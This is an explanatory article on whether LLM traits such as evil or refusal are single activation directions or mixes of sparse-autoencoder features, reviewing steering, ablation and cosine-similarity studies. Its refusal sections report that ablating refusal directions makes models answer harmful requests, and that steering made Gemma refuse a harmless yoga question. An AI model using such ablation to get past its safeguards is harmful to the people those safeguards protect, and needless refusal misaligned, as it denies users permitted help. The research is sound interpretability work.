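# Are behavioural traits in language models single directions or combinations of features?

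## Trait vectors and learned features

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have recognisable behavioural traits. They refuse some requests, flatter their users, make jokes and, after certain kinds of training, act maliciously. Researchers describe such traits in two ways. Some represent a whole trait as a single vector, a list of numbers that they add to the model's internal state to strengthen the trait and subtract to weaken it. Others split the same internal state into tens of thousands of narrower features, such as violence or a formal tone, and treat the trait as a combination of some of them. A trait could easily be both, because a sum of vectors is itself a vector, so it takes some care to find a question on which the two descriptions differ.

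### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called its activation. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation (*Qwen-Scope*, 2026). Those numbers can be treated as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so researchers talk about lengths, angles and directions. A direction is a vector considered without its length. Each layer computes something from the activation it receives and adds the result to it, and the running total is called the residual stream (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, 2026). Anything a researcher adds to that total is also passed to the later layers.

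In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues noticed that a network's vector for "king" minus its vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if the network had a direction for gender. Under the linear representation hypothesis, which generalises this idea, a network encodes concepts as directions, and an activation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes this sum as $h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, whose activation would lie far along the directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramid and peak at once.

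*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept a network uses has a direction, from a weak version, that some do. The strong version has clear counterexamples. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) showed that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. Such examples don't refute the weak version, but Lee and colleagues argue that it is too loose to refute easily. They hold that a claim about a direction is testable only if it specifies the model, layer, concept and data.

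One case in their survey is a network that had learned the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on its activations. The classifiers told white stones from black with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but they told "my" stones from "your" stones with 99 per cent accuracy. The network had a direction for the stones' owner rather than their colour, which was the distinction the researchers had first thought of. Similarly, a model may not divide up behaviour in the same way as human words like "evil" and "sycophantic".

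### The recipe for a trait vector

Wu and Henriksson (2026) set out the usual procedure step by step in *Persona Matters*. They built vectors for seven traits to study how steering affects a model that answers and grades school exam questions.

1. They wrote system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's question. Five asked for the trait and five for its opposite. One of those for "evil" reads: "Your responses should demonstrate evil intentions, focusing on harming people and causing suffering."
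2. They put 20 questions to the model under both kinds of prompt and collected the answers.
3. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the answers from 0 to 100. Only those that reached 50 both for showing the intended trait and for coherence stayed in.
4. They ran the remaining answers through the model and averaged the activations at each layer over the tokens of each answer.
5. They averaged again over all the answers on each side, and subtracted one mean from the other.

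The last step, the difference in means, gives the trait vector:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

Here $D^+$ is the set of answers that show the trait, $D^-$ is the set of answers that show its opposite, and $h(x)$ is the mean activation over answer $x$. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share, such as the English language or the subject of the questions, and leaves their average differences, including unintended ones. If the evil answers also happen to be more theatrical than the good ones, the "evil" vector will also include theatricality.

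The procedure scales to many traits. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) started from 240, with 2,400 positive and 2,400 negative answers for each, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) covered 53. However, the model must produce answers that show the trait. When Zeng and colleagues asked OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to be evil, it refused every time, so there were no positive answers from which to subtract the negative ones. Moskvoretskii and colleagues worked with models that had not yet had any chat training and do not follow system prompts. Instead, they described a character called Alex as malicious or kind and had the model continue the text.

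Steering means adding a multiple of a vector to the residual stream while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the trait and a negative one towards its opposite, but steering can also affect other behaviour. In the small model Qwen3-4B, Wu and Henriksson found that steering towards any of the seven opposites, including "factual" and "serious", lowered the quality of the exam answers. Either the vectors represent more than the traits they are named after or a large push in any direction disrupts the model, and the experiment does not show which.

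Ablation removes a direction instead. With $\hat v$ for the vector $v$ scaled to length 1, the operation is $h' = h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$, which leaves the activation with no component along $v$. If a behaviour then disappears, it depended on that direction. To compare two vectors, researchers use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

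Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Values in between are easy to misread.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles, but a language model represents more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that models fit in many more by letting the directions overlap slightly. Engels and colleagues write an activation as $\sum_i f_i v_i$, where the number of terms far exceeds the number of dimensions, the directions $v_i$ are nearly at right angles, and the strengths $f_i$ are almost all zero on any one token. This sparsity keeps the overlap tolerable, because concepts that are rarely present together rarely interfere with each other.

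A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network that tries to undo the packing. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard equations. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature strengths, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

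The function $\sigma$ sets negative or small values to zero. Each column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a fixed direction in activation space, the columns together are the dictionary, and a feature is one entry of it: a direction, plus a strength that changes from token to token. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat x\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. In practice, He and colleagues penalise the number of active features directly, and other designs cap it. For Qwen3-8B, the SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* have about 65,000 features, sixteen for every dimension, and allow only 50 or 100 to be active on a token.

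A trait vector starts from a word such as "evil" and a set of prompts. An SAE instead learns features from ordinary text, with no trait specified in advance, and another language model usually labels them afterwards, not always correctly. The number of features found for a trait depends on both the model and the SAE. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) notes that SAEs, depending on their size, can split one meaningful behaviour into several narrow features, and it regroups features into clusters to get the behaviour back.

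Researchers can also steer with a single feature. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, add the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream, scaled by the highest strength recorded for that feature. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, ablate features by subtracting each one's contribution (its strength times its direction) from the activation and leaving the rest unchanged.

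### One vector, two descriptions

Put the two methods side by side and it turns out that a trait vector already is a weighted sum of features. Write every activation as what the SAE rebuilds plus an error, $x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + \varepsilon(x)$, and take the difference in means. The constant $b_{\text{dec}}$ cancels, and what remains is

$$v = \sum_i \left(\bar f_i^{\,+} - \bar f_i^{\,-}\right) d_i \;+\; \left(\bar\varepsilon^{\,+} - \bar\varepsilon^{\,-}\right)$$

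The weight of each feature is how much more active it is, on average, in answers that show the trait than in answers that do not. This decomposition is simple algebra and holds for any trait. Running the finished vector $v$ through the encoder is a different operation and can give badly wrong weights. Finding features inside a trait vector does not refute the claim that the trait is one direction, and successful steering with one vector does not refute the claim that the trait is many features, because any weighted sum of directions is itself a direction. A decomposition alone proves little, since 65,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions can be combined to give practically any vector, even a random one, in infinitely many ways.

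A small example with invented numbers makes the difference easier to see. Suppose an SAE has features for cruelty, roleplay (speaking as an invented character) and formal tone, with directions $c$, $r$ and $t$ of length 1 and at right angles. Suppose also that the recipe, applied to "evil", gives

$$v = 6c + 3r + 2t$$

The length of $v$ is $\sqrt{36 + 9 + 4} = 7$, and its cosines with the three parts are 0.86, 0.43 and 0.29. It includes roleplay and formality because the model answered like a stage villain when told to be evil. If the model is asked what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, a question that appears in both Zeng and colleagues and Moskvoretskii and colleagues, steering with all of $v$ produces a formal speech, in a villain's voice, in favour of keeping the money.

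If the three features have separate effects, steering with $6c$ alone gives callous advice in the model's ordinary voice. Steering with $3r$ gives an invented character, who may well be honest, and $2t$ gives the usual honest advice in stiffer prose. If only the single direction $v$ matters to the later layers, each part counts only by its projection onto $v$. The three parts then produce the same evil behaviour at 36/49, 9/49 and 4/49 of the full strength, or about 73, 18 and 8 per cent. Steering with the roleplay feature would therefore favour the one-direction view if it made the model 18 per cent as evil, and count against it if it produced harmless characters.

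Ablation also distinguishes the two. If an activation has 7 units of cruelty and nothing else, ablating $c$ reduces it to zero. Ablating $v$ leaves 1.9 units of cruelty and also changes roleplay from 0 to −2.6 and formality from 0 to −1.7.

### Where the views disagree

In the example, the views differ on whether the parts have separate effects. They also differ on whether the parts vary independently from one situation to the next, and on whether different data for the same trait lead to the same vector.

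If the trait is a single direction, cruelty, roleplay and formality should rise and fall together, always in the ratio 6:3:2. The activations would then move along a line, and the three names would describe a single quantity. If the trait is a combination of features, cruelty should appear without roleplay in a nasty email, and roleplay without cruelty in a bedtime story. Engels and colleagues formalise this test. Under their definition, a representation with several dimensions splits into smaller ones if, after some rotation and shift, its parts are either statistically independent, $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, or never active together. Their example of independent parts is latitude and longitude, and their example of parts that are never active together is dog breeds. The circular representation of weekdays appears to split in neither way. A trait could have the same kind of structure, and both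 views would then be wrong about it.

Zhang and colleagues looked for features of the "Big Five" personality traits in 500 pairs of reactions, each pair showing a high and a low degree of a trait in the same situation. Their agreeableness feature was active in 202 of the agreeable reactions and 45 of the disagreeable ones. After thorough rewording, the counts were 224 and 64, so the feature held up across many situations and phrasings. The neuroticism feature distinguished the reactions less well after rewording, with counts going from 322 and 48 to 252 and 101, which suggests that it had partly been tracking vocabulary. The experiment tested whether one feature follows a trait, but not whether parts of a trait can vary independently.

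Ma and colleagues have measured most directly whether features have separate effects. For each prompt they took the 16 most active features, removed random subsets of them, and checked how well the sum of the individual effects predicted the joint effect. The prediction was mostly good, but interactions between features left some of the joint effect unexplained in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour. They then rotated the 16 features' contributions into 16 others with the same sum in the same subspace, and these predicted the joint effect less well in all 18 comparisons. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the unexplained share of the variance was 2 per cent with the SAE's own parts and 12 per cent with the rotated ones. This matters for the algebra above because it shows that one way of splitting a vector can be better than another even when the sum is identical. However,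 most of the behaviours were small, such as copying a word or choosing a pronoun, and it is an open question whether a trait like cruelty works the same way.

Whole trait vectors combine less smoothly. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with every pair of vectors for 19 traits, 171 pairs in all. Some pairs worked together, in some one trait dominated, and in others both traits were much weaker than when steered alone. Both vectors were applied at full strength, so part of the loss may come from the size of the combined intervention. Either way, the features view doesn't guarantee that effects add up, and if they don't, the components may still be real.

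If a trait is one direction, different ways of eliciting it should give nearly the same vector, whereas if it is a mixture, stories and conversations should bring out different mixes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for "evil" in the open model OLMo-3-7B from character descriptions, dialogues and short stories. The cosines between the three vectors were all below 0.5, yet each vector made the model more evil, by about 10 to 13 points on a 100-point scale when averaged over the three kinds of test. Changing the judge model barely changed the vectors (cosines of 0.93 or more), so the differences came from the texts. The kind of evil also differed. The description vector brought out more violence from wounded pride, while the dialogue vector brought out more harm in the name of ideals and very little sadism. In the invented example, a set of informal stories might give $2c + 6r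 - 3t$. This vector also has length 7, still contains some cruelty, and has a cosine of 24/49, or 0.49, with the first one.

The features view predicts low cosines between vectors for the same trait, but low cosines can also arise because some directions have almost no effect on a model's output. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) point out in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that adding such a direction to a steering vector changes the vector but barely changes the behaviour. They built pairs of vectors for five traits using two different methods. The cosines within the pairs ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, although the steered outputs differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. The result would be stronger if it were clearer how far each vector moved the model from its unsteered state, since two weak vectors would also give similar outputs. Their argument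 still holds without it. Two "evil" vectors may differ because they mix cruelty and roleplay in different amounts, or because they contain different amounts of a direction that has almost no effect. Steering with the difference between the two vectors can test which explanation is right.

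## Refusal as one direction, a cone or a shared set of features

Refusal is the best-known case for a trait being a single direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Their method differed from the one for "evil" only in averaging activations over requests instead of answers. They subtracted the mean for harmless requests from the mean for harmful ones, and in every model they found a vector of this kind that controlled refusal. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Ablating the vector largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests and barely changed their scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics.

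Arditi and colleagues called this an existence proof, meaning that one direction was enough to control refusal but others might do the same. They left open what the direction represents, and suggested "harm" or "danger" as alternatives to "refusal". The yoga answer fits "danger" at least as well as "refusal". In the Llama-2 models, the effect of ablation varied with the system prompt. The ablated 70-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 4 per cent of test requests with its default system prompt, compared with 63 per cent without a system prompt.

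### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions instead of computing them as a difference in means. They started from a random vector and adjusted it in small steps until it met two conditions. Adding more of it had to make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it had to stop the model refusing harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. Ablating the difference in means had lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. With the new vectors this side effect was about 40 per cent smaller on average, so the difference in means had evidently included something besides refusal.

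They then searched for whole regions of such vectors. A concept cone of dimension $N$ is the set

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

where the $b_i$ are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, and every direction in the set must meet both conditions. The weights $\lambda_i$ cannot be negative because subtracting a refusal vector weakens refusal. In two dimensions the cone is a quarter of a plane, and in three it is one corner of a room. To find one, Wollschläger and colleagues adjusted all the edges $b_i$ together, tested them along with random vectors from between them, and restored the right angles after each step.

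They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Quality fell as the dimension grew, with more of the sampled vectors having little effect, especially in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, the cones became much worse beyond four dimensions.

A cone of vectors that induce refusal can be consistent with the one-direction view. Suppose that the later layers respond only to a direction $u$, and that the cone's edges are five vectors at right angles to one another. Each can have a cosine of $1/\sqrt5$, or about 0.45, with $u$, and adding any of them at a little over twice the strength then has the same effect as adding $u$. Ablation is a harder test for the one-direction view. If an activation lies along $u$, ablating a vector whose cosine with $u$ is $c$ leaves a share $1 - c^2$ of the component along $u$, which is 80 per cent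 in this case. If ablating any one edge still stops refusal, either the remaining signal is below a threshold the model needs to refuse, or each edge has a distinct effect.

Wollschläger and colleagues tested this more directly and found that perpendicular directions are not always independent, since ablating one of two perpendicular refusal directions also weakened the other in later layers. They therefore defined two directions as representationally independent if ablating either one doesn't change the cosine between the activations and the other at any layer. They still found several directions that met this stricter condition and controlled refusal better than random vectors, although each new one was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together removed more refusals than ablating the difference in means. Combining differences in means from several layers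 did not produce this improvement.

This is good evidence that refusal has more than one internal route. It is weaker evidence that the routes correspond to different reasons for refusing, because the search optimised every direction to reproduce the same target texts, including refusals and harmful answers generated using the original difference-in-means vector.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to danger. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected 11 sets of requests from four public datasets. Seven sets concern safety or content policy. The other four contain requests that a model cannot sensibly fulfil because they need abilities it lacks (such as transcribing audio), presuppose that it is a person with a body and a past, or are incomplete or ambiguous. For each set, the researchers computed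 a difference in means from 32 of its requests and 32 harmless ones, in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

In Gemma, the cosines between the 11 directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. They ranged from −0.06, between incomplete requests and XSTest, a dataset that tests whether models refuse harmless requests because they sound dangerous, to 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes. The directions formed two clusters, one for the seven safety and policy sets and one for the other four. A cosine of 0.5 is hard to judge on its own, but directions from different samples of the same kind had cosines of about 0.97 to 0.99, so sampling noise does not explain these values. Subject matter does not fully explain them either. Every set covered many topics, and when Joad and colleagues rewrote safety requests as requests on the same topics but beyond the model's abilities, the direction rebuilt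 from them raised the number of refusals that cited inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewritings had small effects of the kind intended, and two had none.

They then steered with each direction on 200 test requests, half harmful and half harmless. The table gives the results for Gemma at two steering strengths. The number before the slash is the percentage of harmful requests refused, and the number after it is the percentage of harmless requests refused. The last column gives the most common kind of refusal, as classified by a language model, and its share of the answers.

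| Requests behind the direction | Strength 30 | Strength 100 | Main style of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety (WildGuardMix) | 97 / 59 | 100 / 100 | safety, 100% |
| General safety (CoCoNot) | 99 / 56 | 100 / 100 | safety, 56% |
| Hate speech | 98 / 65 | 100 / 100 | safety, 72% |
| Help with crimes | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 | safety, 88% |
| Inappropriate topics | 99 / 60 | 100 / 100 | safety, 100% |
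| Professional advice | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 | safety, 100% |
| XSTest | 95 / 65 | 100 / 98 | safety, 60% |
| Treating the model as a person | 95 / 38 | 100 / 97 | inability, 100% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 91 / 38 | 99 / 96 | inability, 100% |
| Ambiguous | 96 / 40 | 99 / 90 | inability, 92% |
| Incomplete | 92 / 38 | 98 / 88 | unclear request, 76% |

At strength 100, Gemma refused nearly every request, whichever direction Joad and colleagues used. Llama and Qwen mostly did the same, although the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in both. With that direction, Qwen refused only 50 per cent of harmful requests and 47 per cent of harmless ones.

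However, the reasons given for refusing varied with the direction. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered with the "incomplete" direction replied that it did not understand and needed more context. With the "person" direction, it explained that it was an AI and had no feelings, and with the "advice" direction, it added that it was not a lawyer. This pattern was clear in Gemma but less clear in Llama, where the "person" direction produced safety refusals more often than any other kind.

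The 11 vectors produce these different styles because the parts they don't share affect what the model writes. This is evidence against the strict one-direction view, under which the vectors could differ only in how strongly they cause the same refusal.

### Is there a single control knob?

Joad and colleagues describe steering as a single control knob for refusal, with every direction offering the same trade-off: a model that refuses more harmful requests also refuses more harmless ones. The results at strength 100 cannot test this well, because any vectors that cause refusal will look alike once the model refuses everything. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the curves remain distinguishable at moderate strength.

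At strength 30, the seven safety and policy directions made Gemma refuse 56 to 82 per cent of harmless requests, while the other four made it refuse only 38 to 40 per cent. All the directions could still control the same mechanism, with some needing a higher strength to produce the same effect. The "person" direction at strength 60 made Gemma refuse 100 per cent of harmful requests and 66 per cent of harmless ones, almost the same as the "crimes" direction at strength 30, with 98 and 66 per cent. But Gemma refused at least 89 per cent of harmful requests even at the lowest strength reported, so the directions had little room to differ on those requests.

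Llama's refusal rates had more room to rise. Without steering, it refused 44 per cent of the harmful requests and 26 per cent of the harmless ones. At strength 1, well below the 2.5 of the main results, the "inappropriate topics" and "incomplete" directions both raised the rate for harmless requests to 30 per cent, but the first raised the rate for harmful requests to 60 per cent and the second only to 46. These figures are rough, with 100 requests of each type, but two directions that turned the same single knob would not produce such a gap. The single-knob description fits strong steering but is doubtful at moderate strength.

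The directions also differ in how much refusal they remove when ablated. Joad and colleagues tested each one on a pool of refused requests of all 11 kinds. In Gemma, no direction removed more than 14 per cent of the refusals, and most removed less than 2. In Llama, they removed 14 to 40 per cent. In Qwen, most removed less than 13 per cent, but the XSTest direction removed 92. Directions built from a mixture of all 11 kinds removed 46 per cent on average in Gemma, 38 in Llama and 35 in Qwen, with large differences between random mixtures. The average mixture therefore removed much more than any single kind in Gemma, but less than the best single kind in Llama and Qwen. The paper's summary table lists 70 to 87 per cent for the mixed direction, but those figures match its detailed results for other selections of requests.

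Geometry explains part of the contrast between steering and ablation. If two refusal directions have a cosine of 0.5, adding the first at double strength pushes the activation as far along the second as adding the second would. Ablation can't be scaled up in the same way, and by the formula above, ablating the first leaves 75 per cent of a signal along the second. Different kinds of refusal can therefore overlap enough that a strong push along any of them causes refusal, but too little for ablating one to disable the rest.

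Overlap between directions cannot explain all the results. In Gemma, the "hate speech" direction had cosines of 0.6 to 0.9 with the other six safety and policy directions, yet ablating it removed less than 1 per cent of the refusals in that cluster. Ablating a different direction, also built from safety requests, removed 96 per cent. Ablating Gemma's single-kind directions seems to have generally failed, even on their own kind of refusal, so their failure to transfer to other kinds is weak evidence for separate mechanisms. A safety direction that did work provides better evidence. With it ablated, Gemma still refused 34 to 45 per cent of the requests it had previously refused in the four non-safety sets, but only 0 to 15 per cent in the seven safety and policy sets. Refusals of impossible or unclear tasks therefore appear to depend partly on something that safety refusals do not.

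### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders for Gemma and Llama to see what the directions have in common. For each kind of refusal, they used contrastive discovery to look for features that were active more often on refused harmful requests than on harmless requests that the model answered. They then averaged the decoder directions of the top ten features and used the average to steer the model.

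In Gemma this again raised both refusal rates, to between 71 and 100 per cent for harmful requests and between 65 and 100 per cent for harmless ones at the highest strength. Random sets of ten features had much weaker effects, which did not grow steadily with strength. Joad and colleagues give no figures for this control, but it counts against the idea that any strong disturbance makes a model refuse. The results in Llama were less consistent. With the features for help with crimes, it refused 98 per cent of harmless requests and only 59 per cent of harmful ones, which is odd because Joad and colleagues had selected these features for their activity on refused harmful requests.

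The selected features also rebuilt the original directions well. For each request, Joad and colleagues summed the contributions of the top refusal features and compared the result with the difference in means for that kind of refusal. The average cosines were 0.85 to 0.97. This is stronger evidence than showing that a direction can be decomposed into features, which is true of any vector, because the sum uses only a limited set of features chosen for their link to refusal. However, they used random features as a control only for steering, not for reconstruction. It would also help to know how well the features for one kind of refusal rebuild the direction for another. If the hate-speech features rebuilt the "incomplete" direction equally well, we would learn little about either from a high cosine.

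Joad and colleagues' main claim about features is that the 11 kinds of refusal share a core and differ in a specialised tail. At each of three layers of Gemma, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on the refused requests, and kept the top 1,000 for each kind. About 880 features appeared in all 11 lists. The core included features that a language model labelled as responding to harmful content, disinformation or requests for impossible knowledge. The tail included features for targeted harassment, exact predictions of the future and the transcription of audio. Some shared features received a label about harm on one dataset and one about the model's abilities on another.

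The size of the core is less certain than its existence. Since so few features are active on any one token, lists of 1,000 may contain many features with no difference in activity. If the ranking broke those ties in the same order each time, the lists would overlap simply because of the tie-breaking. A second problem is that ten of the 11 comparisons used the same pool of harmless requests. The much shorter lists used for steering avoid the first problem, and they support a more modest version of the claim, in which the directions are different weightings of partly shared features and the weights help determine how the refusal sounds.

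### Recognising harm and refusing

Many of the features in the core respond to harmful requests, and none of the labels above describes refusing. This is the ambiguity that Arditi and colleagues had noticed. The requests a model refuses are usually the harmful ones, so a difference in means between harmful and harmless requests mixes recognising harm with deciding to refuse.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by including harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn. Accepted harmful requests lay close to other harmful requests at the first position and close to other accepted requests at the second.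 The models appeared to represent harmfulness at the first position and whether they would refuse at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

Steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone could not distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the models whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". The models normally answer "No" for a request to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

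A reader of a LessWrong post on the study objected that a model that was truly refusing would decline to answer the question instead of saying "No". The researchers replied that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that it may make the model produce words of refusal, whose meaning depends on the context. The objection doesn't undermine the separation between refusal and harmfulness, but it suggests that the refusal direction is something shallower than a decision not to help.

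Their post also reports that harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. The most distinct refusals in the study by Joad and colleagues were unrelated to risk, which reduces the apparent conflict between the two findings.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also found separate sets of features for harm and refusal in two chat models. Changing the harm features changed the refusal features, as one would expect if recognising harm is a cause of refusing.

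How separate the harmfulness and refusal directions look depends on where researchers measure them. *HARC* (2026) found that the cosine between them changes from layer to layer, and that they diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reports a larger range within OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction had a cosine of 0.16 with the refusal direction at a later point. When both directions were measured at the end of the instruction, the cosine was 0.98, because they were computed from largely overlapping sets of examples.

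Reblitz-Richardson also examined what refusal depends on by copying parts of OLMo-3-7B's internal state between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs, then measuring how much the model's refusal signal and moral judgement changed. The copied parts came from a subspace (a set of directions and all their combinations) that represents moral content. As the copied part grew from 1 to 16 dimensions, the share of the effect on moral judgement that carried over rose from 5 to 66 per cent. For refusal, the share levelled off at about a quarter, close to the effect of copying a single harm direction.

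In OLMo, then, refusal seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm and very little on the broader moral content the model uses when asked to judge. However, OLMo refused only about 17 per cent of the most severe requests in one test, so there was little refusal to explain. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, refusal followed the moral content about as closely as judgement did, and ablating refusal lowered the accuracy of the model's moral judgements from 75 to 60 per cent. Harm recognition and refusal may be cleanly separable in some models and entangled in others.

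### Refusal subspaces

Several studies from 2026 treat refusal as a subspace of a few dimensions. Unlike a cone, a subspace allows negative weights, and not every direction in it has to cause refusal.

Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found that one direction was enough in small Qwen3 models but not in larger ones. When the difference-in-means direction was ablated, the models gave harmful answers to 80 per cent of test requests at 1.7 billion parameters, 51 per cent at 4 billion, 7 per cent at 8 billion and 6 per cent at 14 billion. Ablating five directions found by Winninger's method raised the figure to 73 per cent for the 8-billion model and 19 per cent for the 14-billion model. Ablating up to ten random directions had no effect on either model. Size cannot fully explain these results, because ablating a single direction produced harmful answers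 to 65 per cent of requests in the older Qwen2.5 7B, and Arditi and colleagues had found effective single directions in models several times larger. Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before they answer, so refusal may arise at more than one point.

When Winninger added each direction to the activations of the 8-billion-parameter model, only the first reliably caused refusal. The second caused it on some requests but soon made the output incoherent, and the others had almost no effect. The additional directions therefore fail the first of the two conditions for a concept cone. A direction can contribute to refusal without being able to cause it, although Winninger does not rule out a mistake in the implementation.

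*EmoRSS* (2026), a study of how emotional wording makes models refuse too often, defines its subspace as the span of the SAE decoder directions with the largest absolute cosine similarity to the refusal direction. This describes the refusal direction in more detail, but it is not independent evidence that refusal has several dimensions, because that single direction determines which features are included.

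Refusal directions also vary between languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) compared the directions for English, Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir. The Belarusian direction was close to the English one, and steering with the English vector had the strongest effect on Belarusian requests. At layer 30, where the researchers extracted the directions, the Bashkir direction had a cosine of about −0.01 with the English one. But the Bashkir refusal signal peaked later, at around layers 35 to 40, so a comparison at layer 30 alone would have suggested that the signal was missing.

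The number of directions may also depend on how a model learned to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction in the finished OLMo-3 had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest equivalent before chat training, which suggests that the later training largely created it. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traced the concentration of refusal in a few dimensions to repetitive training data. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the training signal from the first word of each refusal accounted for the refusal direction. Since refusals tend to begin in the same few ways, they push the model's activations in much the same direction. In experiments with more varied openings, the changes could spread over more dimensions, and refusal became harder to remove by ablation. If the same holds in larger models, the single refusal direction found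 in 2024 was partly a result of training on many refusals that began with an apology.

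## What cosine similarity does and does not show

Many findings about refusal are cosine similarities between the directions for different kinds of refusal, or between those for refusal and harmfulness. These values are hard to interpret. A cosine of 0.5 can arise because two traits share half their features, or because researchers used the same control answers to compute the directions for two unrelated traits.

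### The chance baseline

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) derive how close in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. The cosine between two random vectors of length 1 is the sum of the products of their coordinates. In $d$ dimensions, each product has a mean of zero and a variance of $1/d^2$, so the sum has a variance of $1/d$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. For $d = 4{,}096$, the standard deviation is 1/64, or 0.016. The angles follow a bell curve, a result that *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) traces to the mathematician Émile Borel. About 95 per cent of random pairs in 4,096 dimensions therefore have cosines between −0.03 and 0.03.

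The baseline is higher when researchers compare a trait vector with every feature in an SAE and report the closest one. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) covers the theory of such extremes. Among $N$ random directions, the best match has a cosine of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{d}}$$

For an SAE with 131,072 features and 4,096 dimensions, this gives 0.076, and the typical best match is slightly lower, at about 0.07.

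A cosine of 0.2 is therefore far above chance, at almost 13 standard deviations for a single pair, but the overlap is still small. If two vectors have a cosine of $c$, the component of one along the other accounts for $c^2$ of its squared length. A feature with a cosine of 0.2 accounts for 4 per cent of a trait vector's squared length. To account for half, it would need a cosine of 0.71.

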